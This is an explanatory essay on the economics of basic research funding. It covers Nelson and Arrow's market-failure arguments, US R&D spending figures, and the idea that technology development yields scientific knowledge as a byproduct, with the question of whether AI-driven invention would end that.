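# Why basic science is underfunded relative to the products it enables: knowledge as a byproduct of paying for technology

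## The argument and the terms it uses

Basic research is the study of how things work, with no particular use in view. In the United States, governments, universities and charities pay for about two thirds of it, while companies pay for most of the work that turns results into products. Economists have held since about 1960 that markets alone fund too little basic research, because many people benefit from it without paying. A good deal of science has also come from people who were trying to make a product work, found that they first had to understand something, and produced knowledge that spread to others. Artificial intelligence has raised the question of whether this will continue, since machines may invent things without anyone learning why the inventions work.

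Radar is a good example of the older pattern. During the Second World War, the US government wanted equipment that could find aircraft and submarines. According to The New Atlantis, its Office of Scientific Research and Development supported the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. To build radar, the laboratory's physicists had to learn how to generate and detect microwaves, and how damp air absorbs them. After the war they published much of this in a 28-volume series that any engineer could buy. One of the physicists, Edward Purcell, drew on the same techniques in December 1945 when he, Henry Torrey and Robert Pound detected hydrogen nuclei in a block of paraffin absorbing radio waves. That effect, nuclear magnetic resonance, became a standard tool of chemistry and later the basis of hospital MRI scanners. Chemists and radiologists thus benefited, without paying,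 from techniques the government had funded to get radar.

The argument runs as follows:

1. Knowledge is worth more to society than to whoever pays for it.
2. Buyers, firms and voters pay mainly for products, and more reluctantly for knowledge.
3. Making products has required people to understand things, and that understanding has spread.
4. Machines may make products without this happening.

If all four premises hold, spending on technology would no longer produce knowledge as a byproduct, and anyone who wanted the knowledge would have to pay for it directly.

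### Where the premises come from, and where they are weak

No single author seems to have set out the whole argument. It draws on the economics of research, where Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow gave the first premise its standard form, on the history of technology, and on recent writing by philosophers and computer scientists about what AI does to understanding. Evans and Duede come close in *After science*, where they describe human control of nature starting to outpace human understanding of it, and in places no longer depending on it at all. They worry that scientists' curiosity will fade as a result. *The Wandering Must Continue* (2026), an essay on pure mathematics, addresses funding. It warns that once machines can generate proofs and software can check them, funding bodies may conclude that human comprehension "no longer needs to be paid for". Funders would then be cutting the budget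 for understanding just when, according to the argument above, it needed a budget of its own.

Sources disagree about whether voters willingly pay for knowledge. The physics blog Backreaction (2015) pointed out that every developed country funds basic research from taxes, and took this as about the clearest expression of public opinion one could ask for. The historian of science James McClellan, quoted in Horgan's *The End of Holy Shit Science* (2025), thinks that governments and taxpayers care nothing for black holes or gravitons. Neither claim settles much, since budgets bundle many things together and voters don't decide on such research separately. The kinds of science that politicians find easy to sell are better evidence. According to the Good Science Project's *Fundamental Research*, the science programmes with the most political appeal are the highly applied ones. Similarly, the historian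 Peter Dear argued in 2006 that television sets and nuclear explosions stand for science in the public mind because they show that science can do things (discussed in The New Atlantis). Federal spending fits this picture loosely. Of the $194 billion that US agencies committed to research and development in fiscal 2024, 24% went to basic research and 49% to development, according to the National Science Board's *The State of U.S. Science and Engineering 2026* (2026). The evidence therefore supports the premise that the public pays mainly for technology, though not that it pays only for technology.

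Vannevar Bush, who ran the wartime research agency, drew the opposite lesson from the history of radar. The weapons were possible, he wrote, "only because we had a large backlog of scientific data" from basic research before the war. Both readings can be true of the same laboratory, whose staff used existing physics and produced new physics. But if Bush was mostly right, developing technology never supplied a large share of scientific knowledge, and losing that share would do less harm than the argument implies.

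Opponents of public funding also use the idea that products generate science. They argue that if companies produce the science they need while developing products, taxpayers need not fund it. Physics Today's *Worth of basic science attacked as a mere myth* reported one such attack, by the science writer Matt Ridley, on the "article of faith" that science would go unfunded if governments did not fund it. People who hold this view rely far more heavily than Bush did on science being a byproduct of technology. Machines that invent without explaining ought to worry them most, because such machines could produce the technology without the science.

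The argument uses "knowledge" to mean both having correct answers and understanding them, and the fourth premise makes sense only when the two are distinguished. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, ask the reader to imagine an oracle that returns correct answers, such as a vaccine or a machine-checkable proof, without explaining why they are correct. People with such an oracle would have plenty of knowledge but might have very little understanding, meaning a grasp of why something works that lets a person predict, adapt and extend it without repeating the full calculation. Unlike knowledge, understanding can't be taken on someone else's word. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) similarly distinguishes science as a tool for solving problems from science as an account of the world that people can follow. The biologist Carl Woese had already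 raised this worry in 2004, when he wrote that a society that lets biology change living things without trying to understand them "is a danger to itself" (quoted in Tech Policy Press' *The Silicon Illusion*).

Understanding also spreads through the people who do research. Graduate students and junior researchers learn by doing the work and watching others do it, and the OECD essay *AI and scientific productivity* describes this training as a key public good that motivates public funding of research. If laboratories need fewer juniors, or employ them mostly to tend automated systems, some of that training is lost, even where the science itself improves.

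The conclusion does not follow without a fifth premise, that people have reasons to want understanding besides its usefulness to inventors. Much of the value that economists find in basic research comes from later products. For example, someone learns how a cell works, and years later someone else uses that knowledge to make a drug. If a machine could make the drug without anybody knowing how the cell works, that part of the value of human understanding would shrink, and a funder could reasonably pay for less of it.

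Heidari and Mohseni offer three such reasons. Understanding is worth having for itself. It lets a community notice and correct failures, including failures of the machines it relies on. And a society cannot contest, or really decide about, what it does not understand. They concede that resources spent on explaining results that already work are not available for finding new ones. Christopher Kempes and David Krakauer, in Nautilus' *Science After Super Intelligence* (2026), accept that usefulness is a good reason to invest in science but think it a weak basis for a philosophy of what science means. They may well be right, which would make budget requests for science harder to write.

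### Definitions

Statisticians classify research using definitions from the *Frascati Manual* (2015), published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Basic research is experimental or theoretical work that aims at new knowledge of the foundations of phenomena, "without any particular application or use in view". Applied research also seeks new knowledge, but is "directed primarily towards a specific, practical aim or objective". Experimental development is systematic work that draws on research and practical experience to create or improve products or processes. Purcell's measurement on paraffin was basic research. A study of why a short-wavelength radar set loses range in damp air is applied research, and building a set that fits inside an aircraft is development.

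The purpose of the work decides its category. A physicist who measures how water vapour absorbs microwaves is doing basic research if she is curious about water, and applied research if she is trying to find out why a radar set failed. A project can also return to an earlier stage, when trials of a nearly finished system reveal problems that need new experimental work. The Estonian Research Council's *Defining Experimental Development* (2019) explains that the manual counts this work as "feedback R&D".

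The full definition of development, reproduced in *National Patterns of R&D Resources* (2026) from the US government's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, includes the phrase "producing additional knowledge". It thus treats new knowledge as a normal result of development, much as the third premise does. The manual also requires research and development to be novel, creative, uncertain, systematic, and transferable or reproducible. A design that any factory could copy but nobody could explain would presumably meet the last requirement, so the official figures might not show the change that the fourth premise describes.

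Economists call a good *non-rival* if one person can use it without leaving less for others. Relativity is non-rival, since engineers can use it to correct satellite clocks without using it up. A good is *excludable* if its owner can stop people from using it without paying. The two properties are independent. The formula of a patented drug is non-rival, since any number of factories could follow it at once, but the patent makes it excludable for some years. Relativity is not excludable, and neither is knowledge of how cells work once someone has published it. The Good Science Project uses both as examples of discoveries that no private funder could have kept from the rest of the world.

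A *spillover* is a benefit from research that goes to people who neither did it nor paid for it. MRI is a spillover from radar. The National Science Board, which oversees the US National Science Foundation, quotes a narrower definition, in which a spillover occurs when one inventor's ideas lead other inventors to new ideas.

### Who pays for research and who does it

Organisations in the United States performed an estimated $993 billion of research and development in 2024, according to NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023*. The table combines totals from that report with shares from the National Science Board.

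| United States, 2024 | Basic research | Applied research | Experimental development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | $145 billion | $180 billion | $668 billion |
| Share of all R&D | 15% | 18% | 67% |
| Share that the federal government funds | 40% | 26% | about 12% |
| Share that businesses perform | 32% | about 64% | 91% |

The two figures marked "about" come from subtraction. The Board's report gives the business share of applied research as 6%, which must be a misprint, since its own totals imply a share roughly ten times as large.

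Universities perform 48% of basic research, much of it with federal money. Businesses fund 34% of all basic research, not far behind the federal government. Basic research is only about 6% of the research and development they fund, but that total is $743 billion, or 75% of all research and development. About 99% of what businesses fund stays inside the business sector, so whether the resulting knowledge reaches anyone else depends on what companies publish, sell or fail to keep secret. Philanthropy is a smaller funder. The Science Philanthropy Alliance's *Science Philanthropy Indicators Report 2026* (2026) estimates that it supplied $27.0 billion for basic and applied research at universities and nonprofit institutes in 2024. That was 21% of the support for their research, compared with half from the federal government.

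The business share of basic research funding is somewhat uncertain. NCSES surveys federal funding by type of research, but it uses a model to estimate the split for all other funders. The 2024 totals also depend partly on what companies expected to spend.

The American arrangement is not unusual. Businesses accounted for 73% of spending on research and development across OECD countries in 2024, up from 67% in 2010, according to the OECD (2026). In the United States they performed 77%. Public funding has meanwhile tightened. The US government's research budget fell 7.9% in real terms in 2025, according to the OECD's early count.

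### Three meanings of "underfunded"

People who call science underfunded may mean that society spends too little on research of every kind. A company stops investing in research when doing more would no longer be profitable, even if other people would benefit. The test is whether another dollar of research would bring society a higher return than the next best use of that dollar. Someone can believe this without having a view about the mix of basic and applied work, and a tax credit for corporate laboratories would be a good way to address it.

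A different complaint is about the balance between basic science and other research. Tony Mills, quoted in the R Street Institute's *In praise of science investment, especially basic research*, holds that American research has become increasingly biased against basic science over the last few decades. Andrews and Shaffer make a similar case from the 2024 figures in *Growing Imbalance in U.S. R&D Spending Threatens Long-Term Innovation Leadership*. They write for the Association of American Universities, whose members would receive much of any increase in basic research funding.

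The NCSES series supports them only from about 2010. Basic research rose from 9% of the total in 1953 to 14% in 1980 and 19% in 2010, then fell back to 15%. During that fall, spending on basic research still nearly doubled in current dollars, from $76 billion to $145 billion, but development grew faster. NCSES changed how it classifies business research in 1998 and university research in 1998 and 2010, so small movements around those years mean little. Deichmann's *Causes and consequences of the shift in primacy* follows the historian Paul Forman in dating the end of basic science's primacy over technology to around 1980, but basic research's share of spending did not start to fall until about thirty years later.

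The numbered argument uses "underfunded" in another sense, relative to spending on the products that science enables, and the comparison is with the value of whole industries. By the National Science Board's figures, American industries that depend heavily on knowledge and technology added $3.3 trillion of value in 2024, so the country spent a little over four cents on basic research for each dollar of that value. Scientific American reports that a $4.5 million grant from the National Science Foundation led to Google's search algorithm, and that the investment has since multiplied more than 100,000 times. Neither figure shows that basic science is underfunded, because four cents might be plenty and a grant chosen after it succeeded is no guide to the average grant.

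Whether four cents is enough depends partly on how much knowledge the other spending throws off. Write *B* for spending on basic research, *T* for spending on applied research and development, and *y* for the knowledge yield, the amount of public knowledge produced per dollar spent on technology. If the unit of knowledge is what a dollar of basic research buys, the total is

*K* = *B* + *yT*.

In 2024, *B* was $145 billion and *T* was $849 billion. If *y* were 0.10, technology would add $85 billion worth of knowledge to what basic research produced. If *y* fell to 0.02, it would add only $17 billion, and keeping *K* constant would take another $68 billion of basic research, nearly 50% more than the country now buys. These values of *y* are invented for illustration, and the official research statistics don't measure it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has estimated since 1988 how much research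 spillovers add to productivity, but a productivity figure can be the same whether or not anyone understood the invention behind it.

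## Why markets buy too little basic research

The first premise, that knowledge is worth more to society than to whoever pays for it, is old. According to the Cato Institute (2020), Francis Bacon suggested in 1605 that pure science underpins applied science, and that no individual could capture its full benefits. Two economists with ties to the RAND Corporation, which did research mainly for the US Air Force, later developed this into a theory of how markets fail. Richard Nelson published "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research" in 1959, and Kenneth Arrow followed in 1962.

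### Nelson: a firm cannot use most of what it finds

Nelson asked how much a society should spend on basic research and why private firms spend less, since they count only the benefits they can collect. When a firm can predict what its research will produce and collect the full value of the results, its interests match society's, and Nelson thought the market would then supply the right amount of applied research.

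Basic research rarely meets those conditions, partly because it works best without a fixed goal. Nelson's example was Louis Pasteur, who was studying chicken cholera when he accidentally inoculated some birds with a weak strain. The birds fell ill but recovered, and they stayed healthy when he later gave them a fresh culture that should have killed them. Pasteur then redirected his research to find out why. A researcher who is free to change direction can learn more per dollar, but an employer can't know in advance which industry the findings will help. The findings may also be facts or laws of nature that are useful mainly in other people's research, and they may take longer to pay off than a firm with strong competitors can wait.

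A firm with many product lines is more likely to benefit from basic research. Nelson wrote that whatever direction such a firm's research takes, "the results are likely to be of value to the sponsoring firm." His example was the chemical company Du Pont, where Wallace Carothers began studying long-chain molecules with no practical objective. Du Pont thought that any breakthrough in a new field of chemistry would probably help some part of its business, and the work led to nylon. Breadth matters more than size here, because a giant company that made only steel would have had little use for nylon.

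*Back to Basics* (Akcigit, Hanley and Serrano-Velarde, 2019) tested Nelson's prediction on French firms between 2000 and 2006. In its model, a basic discovery has *p* further applications on average, spread evenly over *M* industries, and a firm active in *m* of them can expect to use *p* × *m*/*M* of the applications. If a discovery had three further applications across ten industries, a firm in two industries could expect to use 0.6 of them and a firm in five, 1.5. Roughly as Nelson predicted, the French firms active in more industries put a larger share of their research money into basic work. Even so, the model implied that firms failed to capture 68% of the spillovers from basic research across industries. The correlation alone leaves some doubt about cause, because a firm may also enter new industries when its research turns up something useful there.

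Nelson also argued that if firms do any basic research at all, society should buy more of it. The last dollar a firm spends on basic research earns the firm just a dollar but benefits other people too. The proof assumes that basic research is the same good whoever does it and that public laboratories do it no more expensively than firms. Nelson admitted that basic research is not a uniform good and that an airtight proof was therefore impossible.

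### Arrow: information is hard to sell

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, treated all invention as the production of information. Economists had already shown that competitive markets use resources efficiently under certain conditions. Arrow listed three ways these conditions can fail and argued that all three apply to research. Its results are uncertain, its producers can't capture all the benefits, and information is indivisible, meaning that a theorem takes the same work to prove whether one person uses it or a million do.

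Uncertainty would do little harm if people could trade risks freely. Arrow imagined a market in which a farmer could sell some wheat for delivery only if the rains were good, and some for delivery only if they were bad. The farmer would know his income in advance and could plant whatever had the best expected yield. Nobody offers laboratories similar protection, because insurance against a project's failure would give researchers less reason to succeed, much as a fire policy worth more than a warehouse gives its owner a reason to burn it down. A large company can insure itself by running many small projects at once, but Arrow considered this an imperfect solution.

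As a result, firms turn down gambles that society ought to take. Suppose a project costs 10 and has a one in ten chance of returning 120. It returns 12 on average, so a country with a thousand such projects should run them all, but a firm that would go bankrupt after losing 10 may sensibly refuse. The problem is probably worse in practice, because the odds are often unknown. Nelson (2006), in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, thought that both he and Arrow had relied too heavily on neat probabilities. In many cases nobody had imagined the path the research eventually took. The wartime sponsors of radar, for example, could hardly have estimated the chance that it would lead to a hospital scanner.

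Even if the research succeeds, the firm has trouble selling what it has learned, because the first buyer can copy the information at almost no cost and resell it. The firm also faces what economists now call Arrow's information paradox. A buyer doesn't know what information is worth until he has it, "but then he has in effect acquired it without cost". If a chemist offers to tell a battery maker why its cells fail after 500 charges, the battery maker will want to hear the reason before agreeing on a price, and after hearing it has no need to pay. A patent on the remedy would let the chemist speak safely. Without one, the battery maker can only go by what similar advice was worth in the past, and will tend to overpay for poor information and underpay for good.

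Even when an inventor can sell a method, charging for it wastes some of its value. Information is non-rival, so once someone has discovered a method, the efficient price for using it is zero. If the method would save a small factory 3 and a licence costs 5, the factory keeps its old method and society needlessly loses the 3. But at a price of zero, nobody earns anything by discovering methods. Markets therefore reward inventors only by restricting the use of what they invent.

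All of this applies to products too, but Arrow thought basic research suffers more because its output serves only as an input to further research. He gave the example of a metal that tests show resists heat. A complete system of property rights would charge everyone who used the metal for that reason. It would also charge an inventor who tested related metals because of the first result, and then everyone who benefited from that inventor's discoveries. No patent office could keep track of all these charges. The firm that ran the first tests might profit by keeping the result secret, but other researchers would then lose an input and discover less.

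Even perfect patents would leave a bias against major advances. Arrow showed this for inventions that cut production costs. In an illustrative version of his model, a good costs 10 to make, competition holds the price at 10, and buyers take 12 − *p* units at a price of *p*. An inventor who cuts the cost to 9 can charge factories a royalty of 1 on each unit. The price stays at 10, factories sell 2 units, and the inventor collects 2, which is the whole gain. An inventor who cuts the cost to 4 earns most by charging a royalty of 4. The price then drops to 8 and factories sell 4 units. The inventor collects 16, which is 73% of the gain, and buyers get the other 6.

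Nelson and Arrow reached different conclusions about monopolies because they were answering different questions. Nelson thought a monopolist was better placed to fund basic research because it can hold on to a result until the result becomes useful. Arrow found that a monopolist has less reason to invent, because part of the profit from an invention replaces profit it already earns. His comparison assumed that inventors can easily collect royalties, and he accepted that a monopolist might have the advantage where they can't.

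### A choice between two projects

Both arguments depend on the share of a project's value that a firm can capture. In an invented example, a basic research project costs 10, is worth 60 to society and returns 8 to the firm. A new product also costs 10, but is worth 30 to society and returns 15 to the firm. The firm would lose 2 on the basic project and make 5 on the product, so it builds the product, even though the basic project would give society a net gain of 50, compared with 20 for the product.

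The firm captures 13% of the value of the basic project and 50% of the value of the product. The table shows what happens as the 13% share rises and everything else stays the same.

| Share of the 60 that the firm captures | Return on basic project | Profit on basic project | Choice if the firm can run only one | Choice if it can run both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 8 | −2 | Product | Product only |
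| 17% | 10 | 0 | Product | Product; basic project breaks even |
| 20% | 12 | 2 | Product | Both |
| 25% | 15 | 5 | Either | Both |
| 30% | 18 | 8 | Basic project | Both |

A firm with money and staff for both projects starts doing the basic one at about 17%. If both projects need the same scientists, the firm doesn't choose the basic one over the product until 25%. Similarly, a grant of 3 would make the original basic project profitable, but a firm with room for only one project would still prefer the product until the grant passed 7.

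The gap between the two shares matters as much as their level. A firm that captured the same share of both projects would always rank the basic one first, because it is worth 60 and the other is worth 30. The firm might still do too little research, since neither project pays at a share of 10%. The claim that basic science is underfunded relative to products therefore depends on basic knowledge leaking considerably more than product knowledge does.

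Knowledge Problem's *Should the Government Fund Scientific Research?* objects that free riding does not prove a shortage, because a firm will do research that earns enough to cover its costs, even if others also benefit. The 20% row shows this, since the firm runs the basic project although four fifths of the value goes to other people. The objection works for a single project that a firm must either fund in full or reject, but it is weaker for a whole research budget, because some of the projects a firm rejects as unprofitable would have benefited society.

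### How much innovators keep

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators keep about 2.2% of the value that innovation creates. His estimate covers American businesses outside farming between 1948 and 2001, and includes only what innovators earn above the normal return on an equally risky investment.

His model starts with an innovation that lowers the cost of making something from *C*₀ to *C*₁. Rivals still produce at the old cost, so the innovator can set a price between the two:

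*P* = *C*₁ + *α*(*C*₀ − *C*₁),

where *α* is the share of the saving that the innovator keeps. If *α* is 0.07 and the cost falls from 100 to 90, the price falls to 90.70 and customers get the other 9.30. The innovator's share then shrinks at a rate of *λ* a year, as patents expire and rivals imitate the innovation or improve on it. If productivity grows steadily at a rate of *h*, the innovators' extra profit settles at

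*μ* = *αh*/(*λ* − *h*)

as a proportion of costs. Nordhaus could therefore work out *α* from how much profit margins rise when productivity grows faster. He could not estimate *α* and *λ* together, so he set *λ* at 20% a year, partly on the evidence of how long owners go on renewing patents. Eight versions of the calculation then gave values of *α* between about 6% and 10%, and he took 7% as his central figure. On those numbers an innovator keeps 7% of the saving at first, 2.6% after five years and less than 1% after ten, while customers go on benefiting. Adding up the future, with growth of 3% a year and a discount rate of 10%, he arrived at 2.2%. The lowest and highest estimates were 1.3% and 3.3%.

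He did not publish the formula for that last step. The natural choice is *α*(*r* − *g*)/(*λ* + *r* − *g*), where *r* is the discount rate and *g* is growth. It gives 1.8% with his rounded inputs, or 2.2% if *α* is 8.3%, the average of his eight estimates.

Nordhaus's 2.2% leaves out the normal return, so it counts only what innovators earn after recovering their costs and making an ordinary profit. In the two-project example, he would count the product's profit of 5 out of a net gain of 20, and would ignore the 10 that covered the firm's costs. A low figure is thus compatible with firms doing plenty of research. Cafe Hayek's *What a Bargain!* (2004) reads too much into the figure by saying that society pays $2.20 for every $100 of benefit from innovation. Econlib (2004) gave another reason not to be surprised by the low figure: corporate profits are only about 10% or 15% of GDP, and much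 of that is the ordinary return on plant and equipment.

Nordhaus also didn't separate basic research from other sources of innovation. His measure of productivity growth includes improvements that no firm could have charged for, such as better weather forecasts. It also includes the effects of foreign inventions in America but misses those of American inventions abroad, and he couldn't tell which way this pushed the result. Price statistics partly miss the value of new products. Profits and productivity also rise and fall together over the business cycle, and when he tried to model their movement from year to year, he got impossible results, including negative rates of decay. Industries also differ widely from the average. Drug companies seem to keep a substantial fraction of the value of new drugs, while farming became much more productive without making farmers or their suppliers especially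 profitable. The estimate is good evidence that customers get most of the benefit of innovation, but it provides little evidence about whether firms keep a smaller share of the benefit from basic research than from product development.

Chatbots are a recent example of a product whose makers capture little of its value. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), estimated that generative AI was worth $97 billion to Americans in 2024 beyond what they paid for it. OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google took in about $7 billion in American revenue from it that year. *What is Generative AI Worth?* put the benefit at $116 billion a year in July 2025 and $172 billion in March 2026, using experiments that measured how much people would have to be paid to give up chatbots for a month. In 2026 the average amount was $124.50 and the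 median was $11.40, so a minority of users who value chatbots highly accounts for most of the total.

### What patents can protect

Patents raise the share of the value that a firm captures, mainly for products. The owner of a drug patent can see when a rival starts selling the drug, and can sue. Nobody can patent a law of nature, and even if someone could, they would face the problem of Arrow's heat-resistant metal, because the law's most valuable uses might be several discoveries away.

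The legal line is less clear than this suggests. In 1959 Nelson assumed that nobody could patent natural phenomena, and in 2006 he wrote that he "turned out to be wrong on this". American courts endorsed the principle but found it hard to say what counts as natural. Early in the twentieth century, one court accepted a patent on purified adrenaline because adrenaline never occurs in pure form in nature. Patents on purified proteins and isolated genes followed. Myriad Genetics held patents on BRCA1 and BRCA2, two genes that affect a woman's risk of breast cancer, and Nelson reported that it used them to control both testing and research on the genes. In 2013 the US Supreme Court ruled that isolating a natural gene does not make it patentable.

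Nelson thought that stronger patents on science would do more harm than good, even if they led firms to do more of it. A patent on a finished drug raises its price, so some patients go without, but a patent on something researchers need can stop them from finding the drug at all. He described a patent that covered an antibody that recognises stem cells and also claimed other antibodies with the same target. One company held an exclusive licence. Another company developed the first workable way of isolating the cells, but it lost the resulting lawsuit and in effect closed down.

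### Prizes, fame and philanthropy

A prize avoids the waste of charging for information, because a sponsor pays the inventor and everyone else can use the result for free. But the sponsor has to describe the winning result in advance, which is possible for a vaccine against a known disease and much harder for an unexpected result like Pasteur's surviving chickens. If a sponsor instead rewards discoveries afterwards, as the Nobel committees do, the money arrives too late to pay for the laboratory.

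Some people do research that pays badly because they want to be known for it. Marginal Revolution's *The returns from innovation* (2004) suggests that fame makes up for some of the underinvestment in new ideas. Cafe Hayek reports that Nordhaus thought excessive optimism might also lead innovators to work for so little. Fame suits basic research particularly well because scientists usually earn it by publishing. Arrow also stressed motives other than money. He observed that universities, governments and private individuals did most basic research, and called the fit between teaching and research "something of a lucky accident". Philanthropy also makes up for some of the underinvestment.

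Nelson and Arrow therefore showed that markets left to themselves would buy too little basic research. They did not show that any actual country buys too little, because governments and donors already pay for much of it. Sceptics doubt that governments ever needed to fund research. According to the Cato Institute, war pushed the British and American governments into funding it, and Vannevar Bush argued for peacetime funding because he feared losing the corps of scientists he had recruited. In *A Science Funding Contrarian*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Nelson answered a similar case by the biochemist Terence Kealey. He pointed out that drug companies develop nearly all modern medicines with private money but rely heavily on knowledge from publicly funded research. This shows that firms use public science, but not how much research they would have paid for without public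 funding.

### When firms do too much research

Competition can also lead firms to do more product research than society needs. Suppose a patent will bring its owner 24, and developing the invention costs 10. Two firms with equal chances of getting the patent can each expect to bring in 12, so both try to develop it. Society pays 20 for an invention that one firm could have produced for 10. A firm can also profit by taking customers from a rival. Suppose it spends 10 on a product worth only 3 more than the existing one, but takes over sales that were earning the rival 12. The firm comes out ahead, while society loses 7.

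Jones and Williams (2000), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, included both effects, along with spillovers, in a model of economic growth. They found that an economy typically still does too little research. The only exceptions arose when firms duplicated each other's work to an extreme degree and real interest rates were also very high. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999) acknowledges serious theoretical objections to public support for research but finds that the evidence still favours the presumption of underinvestment.

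These effects give less reason to doubt that basic research in particular is underfunded. Scientists race each other for discoveries, and some of that effort is wasted. But a firm can't take a rival's customers by discovering a law of nature, and the prospect of a patent mainly draws firms to compete on products. When Akcigit and colleagues separated basic from applied research, they found that the French economy devoted nearly the right amount of resources to research overall, but too much to applied research and too little to basic. In their model, a uniform subsidy for private research did little good because it encouraged firms to do even more applied research, which they were already doing too much of.

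## Science as a joint product of technology

Spending too much on applied research would do less harm if applied work also produced basic knowledge. Economists call two goods *joint products* when the same activity produces both, and their usual example is raising sheep, which yields mutton and wool. If nobody pays for the wool, it is a byproduct of producing mutton. Knowledge can also be a byproduct of technology, as when the engineers who built radar had to find out how damp air absorbs microwaves.

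Producers can change the proportions of their joint products. When wool became cheap, some farmers switched to hair sheep, which grow little wool and need no shearing. Companies can likewise choose methods of inventing that produce more knowledge or less, and a company that earns nothing from the extra knowledge has little reason to pay for the method that produces it.

"Joint product" describes how knowledge gets made, while "spillover" describes who benefits from it. A steelmaker that finds out why an alloy cracks and keeps the finding secret has made a joint product without any spillover. A drug company that reads a university's paper on bacteria enjoys a spillover, but the knowledge was not a joint product if the government paid for it directly. Nuclear magnetic resonance was both, since the techniques came out of radar work and chemists used them without paying for them.

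### A simple model

With *D* standing for direct spending on science, the earlier formula for public knowledge, in which technology spending *T* has a knowledge yield of *y*, becomes

*K* = *yT* + *D*.

With *T* = 100, *y* = 0.2 and *D* = 15, technology produces 20 units of knowledge and science funding produces 15, for a total of 35. More than half of the knowledge in this hypothetical country comes from budgets that people don't consider science budgets.

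The lower *y* is, the more new knowledge depends on the science budget. Abolishing that budget would reduce this country's new knowledge by 43%. If *y* were 0.02 instead, technology would supply only 2 units, and the reduction would be 88%. People who disagree about public funding for science often have an unstated disagreement about *y*.

The yield, *y*, is *m* × *s*, where *m* is the knowledge produced per unit of spending on technology and *s* is the share of that knowledge that becomes public. If *m* is 0.5 and *s* is 0.4, then *y* is 0.2. An industry that learns a lot but keeps most of it secret can have the same yield as one that learns little and publishes all of it, but a government would need different policies for the two.

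The model assumes that *y* is fixed and that the two sources are independent, but science makes some technology cheaper, and technology supplies scientists with instruments. The model also measures knowledge in dollars, although nobody knows how to put a dollar value on the second law of thermodynamics.

### Practical work that produced science

Engineers had been running steam engines for over a century when Sadi Carnot, a French army engineer, asked in 1824 whether there was a limit to the work that heat could produce. He concluded that the limit depended only on the temperatures between which an engine ran. In the form that later physicists gave his result, an engine can turn at most a fraction 1 − *T*c/*T*h of its heat into work, where *T*c and *T*h are the temperatures of its cold and hot parts, measured from absolute zero. An engine with a boiler at 100°C and a condenser at 40°C can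 therefore convert at most 16% of its heat, however well it is built. Around 1850 Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson turned Carnot's reasoning into the second law of thermodynamics, which also applies to chemical reactions and stars.

The steam engine is the standard example of technology producing science, but it fits the joint-product model awkwardly. Engine makers gave Carnot something to explain, but they didn't pay him, and his explanation came decades after they had spent their money. By 1800, the steam industry had yielded very little scientific knowledge.

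Louis Pasteur's work on fermentation is a better example of a joint product. In 1856 a distiller in Lille named Bigo, who made alcohol from beet juice, asked him why some of the vats were going sour. Pasteur looked at samples under a microscope and found round yeast cells in the healthy vats and much smaller rods in the sour ones, which contained lactic acid. He later argued that living organisms cause fermentation and that different organisms make different products, and he discovered that some of them live without oxygen. The work helped distillers and winemakers stop their products spoiling and also helped found microbiology, so it would be hard to divide its cost between the practical and scientific results.

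Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, supplied several more cases. In the early 1930s the company asked Karl Jansky to find the source of the static that disturbed transatlantic radio calls. He traced some of it to thunderstorms and a steady hiss to the Milky Way. This discovery began radio astronomy, but Bell had the answer it needed and put Jansky on other work. An amateur, Grote Reber, built the next radio telescope in his yard in Illinois.

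Bell's transistor came from an attempt to replace vacuum tubes, which burned out and used a lot of power. William Shockley designed an amplifier in which an electric field would control the current through a piece of semiconductor, but it barely worked. John Bardeen suggested that electrons trapped at the surface were shielding the interior from the field. He and Walter Brattain tested this with experiments on the surface, which led them to the first transistor in December 1947. Knowledge of semiconductor surfaces was thus a joint product of the effort to build an amplifier. But Shockley's design depended on the quantum theory of solids, which physicists had worked out around 1930 for reasons unrelated to telephones.

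The discovery of the cosmic background radiation is a weaker example of science as a joint product than people often suppose. In 1964 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson were using a horn-shaped antenna in New Jersey that Bell had built for experiments with communications satellites. They picked up a faint noise from every direction, which physicists at Princeton recognised as radiation left over from the early universe. But Bell had hired both men as radio astronomers and had let them use the antenna for astronomy. Spending on the antenna belongs under *T*, but their salaries look more like direct spending on science by a telephone company.

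Jansky's case shows a limit on what people learn from developing technology. An engineer has reason to stop asking questions once the product works or the problem turns out to be harmless. Francis Bacon complained about this in 1620, in a passage Deichmann quotes. He wrote that there were plenty of mechanical experiments but few that added to people's stock of concepts, because the craftsman would not think about anything that had no bearing on his project.

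### Science that came first

In other cases the science came first and the technology followed, often slowly. Deichmann gives the example of DNA, which Friedrich Miescher discovered in 1869. Biologists then had to establish that genes are physical things attached to chromosomes, that DNA is a very large molecule, that genes consist of it, what shape it has and how it encodes information. In 1971 Paul Berg spliced together genes from two viruses, and biotechnology grew from there. The first human mRNA vaccine, against rabies, came in 2013, about fifty years after messenger RNA was discovered.

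Spending on technology would not have produced these discoveries at any plausible knowledge yield. In 1869 nobody was spending anything on genetic engineering, so *T* and *yT* were both zero in that field. Technology can raise scientific questions only where a technology exists or someone is trying to build one. This limit seems a better argument for direct funding than the length of the delays, because a long delay mostly shows that the payoff was uncertain.

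Work on synthetic dyes both drew on basic chemistry and advanced it. August Kekulé proposed a structure for benzene in the 1860s, and the chemists Carl Graebe and Carl Liebermann used it to work out part of the structure of alizarin, the red dye in madder root. They then made alizarin from anthracene, which helped confirm the structure. Chemists of the period generally treated a successful synthesis as proof that they had understood a molecule, so making the product also tested the theory behind it. Deichmann adds that most academic chemists continued to do basic research as the German dye industry grew.

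### Bush, Rosenberg, Stokes and Ridley

Vannevar Bush's 1945 report to the US president, *Science, the Endless Frontier*, called basic research "the pacemaker of technological progress". He wrote that new products and processes are "founded on new principles and new conceptions", which researchers develop in the purest parts of science. In the model's terms, Bush thought that *y* was small and that *T* would eventually produce nothing new if *D* stopped.

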